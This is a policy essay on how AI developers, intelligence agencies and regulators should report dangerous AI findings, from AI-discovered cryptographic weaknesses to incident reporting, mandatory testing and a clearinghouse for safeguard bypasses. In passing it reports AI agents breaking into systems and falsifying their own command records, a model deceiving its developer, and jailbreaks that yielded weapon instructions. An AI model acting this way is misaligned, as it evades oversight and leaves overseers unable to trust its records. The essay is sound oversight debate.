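Anthropic could publish its attack on HAWK because no bank or browser relied on HAWK. Publication also let outsiders check the result. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so Anthropic could send its code to anyone who wanted to see it recover keys. For the December weaknesses, outsiders have only the companies' statements and confirmation from two governments that won't share the evidence.

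Comparing HAWK with the December case suggests a reasonable rule that developers should publish the full attack if nobody could use it against a deployed system, and otherwise withhold the method. Anthropic seems to have followed this rule in November too, when it published its impractical attack on post-quantum cryptography but kept the elliptic-curve finding private. The rule doesn't cover whom to tell first or how long to keep the method secret.

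### The case for telling Washington first

The US government had the expertise to judge the finding and the authority to make its own agencies act. Its warning was also more credible than a company's would have been, because a developer that announces its unreleased model can break encryption may seem to be advertising. The government also had classified channels to allies, through which the NCSC learned of the discovery. Telling dozens of governments at once would have made a leak much more likely.

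The NSA's public warning supports the companies' decision. The agency protects American government systems but also intercepts foreign communications, so it could have kept the weakness secret and used it against other countries' encryption for as long as possible. Instead it urged a faster move to stronger encryption. Valsorda noted that the NSA even recommended a widely available combination of old and new methods that it had previously opposed.

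This doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The NSA may have known for some weeks which foreign systems were vulnerable while their owners did not, and only the agency and the companies know how long that lasted. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the vendor has a reason to fix the flaw, but an intelligence agency also has a reason to leave it unfixed so it can exploit it. The agency therefore shouldn't be the only outside party with a say in the timing.

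### Who was left out

Even the representative of Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, could not explain why the details were secret. The public doesn't know what other governments received before 2 December. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN, Politico reported that European experts fear becoming dependent on American intelligence if Washington restricts access to this research. The companies could have reduced that fear by notifying a few other national cybersecurity agencies at the same time, or by saying which governments had been told.

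Cryptographers complain instead that they cannot judge whether P-384 or RSA will hold without knowing what attack worked. Confidence in a cryptographic method comes from many people trying and failing to break it. Without the details, cryptographers may recommend a stopgap that a small improvement to the attack would defeat. This is a real drawback, but publishing the attack now would give attackers the same information.

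Ordinary users know the least about these weaknesses. Suppose a Belgian clinic sends patient records over a connection that relies on a 256-bit curve. To judge its risk, it needs to know whether an attack costs thousands or billions of dollars, and whether an attacker would still want the records in ten years. Bellovin points out that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more, while most people needn't worry that someone will eventually read their shopping history. The clinic falls between the two, and nobody has published even a rough estimate of what an attack would cost.

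Naming the affected curves and giving a broad range for the attack's cost would have helped the clinic without teaching anyone how to carry out the attack. The cost range might encourage a rich attacker to look for the method, but the advisory had already revealed that it was worth looking for.

### The NSA and the next discovery

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reported that both companies kept testing, but Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused work. They may have continued for a while and then stopped. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports that it had requested a pause,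 according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to* (2026).

In their joint statement, the companies justified their research as a way to give defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This reads like a polite disagreement with the NSA, though the companies did not mention a request to pause.

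Reuters reported that the NSA is also considering formal rules that could require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, give the agency a first look at findings and limit how commercial AI users can search for weaknesses in algorithms (The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*). The first-look rule would make mandatory what OpenAI and Anthropic did voluntarily. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) compared the agency's private efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". That description is fair if the agency is setting limits that the public can't read, much as the White House has done with its framework for testing models.

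*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that companies and independent experts object that such controls would harm national security. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) similarly argues against a permanent monopoly over discovery. A duty to notify the NSA is easier to defend than a clearance requirement, because researchers would have to report dangerous results but would not need permission to look for them. A clearance requirement would also shut out many foreign academics, who are some of the most useful people to check the NSA's advice because they have no allegiance to the agency.

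## Proposals for who should report

The NSA's first-look rule would have an intelligence agency hear first about one kind of adverse finding. Other proposals would give that role to a civilian agency, a regulator, an accident investigator or an independent clearinghouse. Most clearly specify who should report, but few set a deadline or specify who would review a decision to withhold information.

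| Proposal | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What may be withheld | Who reviews the withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on developers | Developers to government; risks also to other developers and outside experts | Not set | Model designs and, in some cases, the developer's name, from everyone but government | Nobody named |
| British tester with legal powers | Developers give models to the tester or a regulator | Before release | Not settled | Not settled |
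| US mandatory testing bill | Developers to the Department of Energy | Before release | Not settled; some tests classified | Nobody named |
| Air-accident model | Operators to an investigator, which reports to the public | In aviation, a first report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible | Cockpit recordings and witness statements | A designated authority, such as the High Court in England |
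| Clearinghouse for failed safeguards | Researchers to the clearinghouse, which tells developers and governments | A limited embargo of unspecified length | Full prompts and harmful outputs | Nobody named; an independent expert would hear appeals about severity |

### A duty on developers to report to government

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell the government how they build and use their models. Developers would share information about risks and safeguards with the government, other participating developers and selected outside experts.

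The risk reports would include test results, near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities, so a finding would be reportable even if nobody had been hurt. Northgate, the fictional developer whose model gave substantial help with a biological weapon, owed no incident report in California or New York, but it would report the result under this plan.

The plan would also have changed how OpenAI and Anthropic handled their cryptographic discovery. Its list of reportable events includes a model finding a new weakness in a cryptographic product, and both the government and outside experts would hear about it. Trusted cryptographers could then have checked whether P-384 was a safe stopgap, though telling more people would have added some risk of a leak.

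Developers would receive reports only if they contribute their own, which would give them a reason to join. Some reports might go to developers and experts with the reporting company's name removed, but a government body that could keep the information secure would get the name.

The biggest weakness of Kolt and colleagues' plan is that the public would not receive the reports. A government could fail to act on an alarming report, and nobody outside the scheme would know. The plan also leaves open whether reports should be due a set number of days before or after release, or when a model crosses a danger threshold. A threshold would be harder to define but would also cover models that a company never releases.

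No country has adopted the whole plan. The EU comes closest with its Model Report, which developers send only to the AI Office. In the United States, the plan built on an order by President Biden that made developers report safety-test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require American developers to write a "national security case" for each frontier model before deploying it, and to report incidents afterwards. A written case would be useful because a later test result could clearly contradict it.

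### A British institute with legal powers

Britain's Labour government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models after it took office in 2024. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the press expected the bill to make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and to turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day.

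MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. The campaign group ControlAI wants to make UK AISI the regulator.

A separate regulator seems better for disclosure because developers may speak more freely to testers who can't punish them. A regulator could also have investigated the institute's own failed test in July.

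Pressure for a law grew in November, when Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and inadequate protection for whistleblowers. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

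On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called on developers to let independent researchers test models before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said (Constantin 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). She also compared UK AISI's £80 million a year with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, a ratio of about one to 25,000.

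The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory testing the next day. He argued that a British law could leave the country without access to models developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government would rather seek international safeguards during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of acting before those talks finish.

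Reynolds's worry is reasonable, since a developer could skip a medium-sized market if its rules were too burdensome. But Britain lost early access to at least one model in September even though it had passed no law. The EU requires developers to file a report before launch, and the main ones haven't left, though Europe is a much bigger market. Reynolds's objection also applies only partly to a right to test models, because he opposed laws that would slow AI development, and testing need not delay a release by much.

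As of early December, the promised bill has not become law and UK AISI still tests by agreement. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). That is a small improvement on the silence over Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

### Mandatory testing in the United States and the crash-test comparison

In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Developers that released a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

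The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. It would close the largest gap in CAISI's position by making testing compulsory. It would do less for the public, because the department would give developers formal reports on their own models but would not have to publish them.

American car safety rules show what a publication duty could add. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys its test cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't refuse the test. Manufacturers must also display the agency's star ratings on the window stickers of new cars, so they can't hide a poor rating from buyers.

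The comparison breaks down in several places:

- A dealer will sell the agency exactly the car it needs to test. Nobody sells a closed model with its safeguards removed, so AI testers still need the developer's help or a legal right to it.
- Carmakers can study a crash test in advance, and a car redesigned to pass it will usually protect people better. A model that has seen the test questions may score better without being any safer.
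- A car on the road stays much the same. A developer can change a model's filters overnight, which makes a published rating out of date.
- A poor crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash, whereas a detailed report on a failed safeguard may help an attacker.

The first problem doesn't apply to open-weight models, so regular public ratings would be easiest to start with those.

### An investigator on the model of air-accident boards

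When an airliner crashes, a specialist body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates. It aims to find the cause and prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The airline and manufacturer have to preserve the evidence, and the body decides what to examine. It publishes its conclusions even if they embarrass either company or the aviation regulator.

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. An accident board, which could set its own scope, could have asked how quickly OpenAI recognised the attack and told the victim. It could also have examined the decisions behind UK AISI's July test.

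The best-known AI proposals borrow from a different part of aviation safety, the routine reporting of mistakes and near misses. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a voluntary incident hub, based partly on a confidential service to which American pilots and air traffic controllers report errors. It would also accept reports of situations likely to cause harm, including dangerous AI abilities, so a test result could qualify. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, called the lack of incident reporting "a concerning gap" in Britain's plans.

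On 19 October 2026 the British government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A week earlier, Narayan had told Parliament that ministers were also considering how organisations could identify and report near misses.

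Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised the clause for giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If that reading is right, Reynolds was rejecting a testing law while his own government was taking similar powers for ministers. Much about how those powers would work will depend on the detailed rules. The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), so it was close to becoming law. An investigation run by ministers would differ from one run by an accident board because ministers could decide what to publish.

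Air-accident investigation also depends on conditions that don't hold for AI. Everyone notices when an airliner crashes, but Anthropic took about seven months to find a break-in by one of its models. Pilots can't easily falsify flight recorders, whereas agents in the Hugging Face case falsified parts of their own command records. Airliner crashes are rare enough to investigate thoroughly, but a board facing tens of thousands of AI incidents, most of them harmless, would need rules for choosing which to investigate.

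The biggest difference is that an accident board starts work after something has gone wrong. A model that can help make a biological weapon causes no damage to investigate until someone uses it for that purpose, so there would have to be a duty to report test results as well as an investigator.

### A shared channel for failed safeguards

Outsiders who find a way past a model's safeguards often can't report it to anyone who can act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that when Barton-Cooper tried to tell xAI in October 2025 about a bypass that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply. Google directs users to report problems through buttons in its products, which give them no place to explain how a bypass works.

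OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports about weapons-related bypasses, but researchers have to sign confidentiality agreements first. Under Anthropic's terms, researchers need its consent to disclose even bypasses it has already fixed. A researcher whose method also works on a competitor's model may therefore be unable to warn the competitor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower agreements now and an independent clearinghouse later. The clearinghouse would check each report, grade its severity, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Developers would have a limited period to fix the problem. The researcher could then publish a general account, and the clearinghouse would release statistics on how often each model's safeguards failed and how long the fixes took.

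Those statistics would benefit the public by allowing comparisons between named developers without describing any attack. In the meantime, developers would publish their grading rules, and researchers could appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the number of overrulings in its published figures, which would give it a reason not to overrule often.

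In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released an early version, an open-source tool called FLARE-AI. It sends reports to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated software fixes since 1988, but developers can ignore them. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders can't see how much they share.

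A clearinghouse is the most practical of the proposals because it needs no new law, but it is also the narrowest. It could handle a faulty filter, but it could do little about a finding that a model deceives its developer, and it couldn't arrange a fix for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Developers have reasons to underreport

Every plan that starts with the developer reporting its own results faces the objection that bad results can drive away customers and invite lawsuits. Kolt and colleagues add that no company wants to be the only one admitting problems. Developers also rate the severity of reported safeguard bypasses themselves, and they benefit from low ratings.

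The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects some evidence from inside the companies. A former OpenAI policy researcher told its author that approval was much harder to get for "publishing a problem without also publishing a solution". Anthropic's account of Apollo Research's warning about Claude Opus 4 included both a problem and a solution. The post acknowledges that much research may go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as lack of time, and it concerns research more than test results, so it is fairly weak evidence that developers hide dangerous findings.

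Car companies behave similarly. The post cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the self-driving car industry and found that companies treat crash data as a competitive advantage. One interviewee called data "the new gold". Public crash tests don't remove the motive to keep that data private, because they cover only what the government chooses to test.

One argument for having developers report is that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed a good deal that no law required, including break-ins the victims hadn't noticed. A stronger argument is that nobody else can report first, because developers run most of the tests, often on models no outsider has seen. Removing them from the process would only delay the news. It makes more sense to keep their duty to report and add penalties for false reports, along with auditors and protected employees who can reveal what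 a company left out.

### Governments may suppress or exaggerate findings

Giving the findings to a government creates a different problem, because it may use or withhold them to suit its own interests. The Trump administration stopped CAISI from reporting on American models but cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a finding it never published. Officials also used accurate results on Chinese models to promote American ones. A British government eager for investment could also be tempted to play down a finding.

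Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient should have independence, secure systems, technical skill and the authority to act. They do not explain what developers should do if the recipient loses its independence. Their plan offers some protection, because outside experts would receive the risk findings and would know if officials misrepresented them. But experts who had promised confidentiality might be unable to say so publicly.

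Governments should still be involved, since only they can compel a company to hand over a model or order it to stop. The car safety agency publishes its ratings routinely and on a common scale, so an official who wanted to hide one result would have to explain a missing rating. A law requiring a short public notice for every completed test could give AI testers some of the same protection. Sending the results to a second body, such as a legislative committee, would also make exaggeration harder.

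### Publication can help attackers

As with CAISI's reports, this argument is much stronger for working attack methods than for scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would similarly let researchers publish a general account of a bypass but keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential.

Confidential reporting has security risks too. Kolt and colleagues warn that attackers could intercept the reports or that the intended recipients could misuse them. The people most exposed to an attack would also get no warning from the reports.

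An attack risk can justify withholding or delaying a passage, but someone other than the developer or the testing agency should review the decision. In England, air accident investigators keep cockpit recordings confidential, but anyone who wants one released can ask the High Court to weigh the benefit against the harm to future investigations. A judge with a security clearance, or a small panel, could do the same for AI.

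### A duty to report may discourage testing

A developer that must report every alarming result can avoid the duty by running fewer tests, a risk Kolt and colleagues acknowledge in their own plan. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars' warning that written records of a danger may later help people who sue the company prove negligence. That could give a developer a reason not to answer a researcher who reports a bypass.

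The most direct solution is to require the tests as well as the reports. Carmakers can't avoid a poor safety rating by skipping crash tests, because the government runs its own. Requiring tests works less well for AI, because a developer can satisfy the rule with a weak test and nobody knows in advance every danger to test for. Government testers and embedded evaluators would have to look for dangers the developer's tests missed.

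Legal protection could also encourage developers to report. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through the confidential service usually avoid a penalty, and Kolt and colleagues suggest similar "safe harbors" for AI developers. Such protections can easily become too generous. In April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, which Anthropic called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI later backed away from the bill.

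A narrower rule from air-accident investigation would be safer. American courts can't use the safety board's conclusions about the cause of a crash as evidence in a damages case, but victims can still sue and use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer's own analysis of a bad test result out of court without protecting the company from the consequences of releasing the model anyway.
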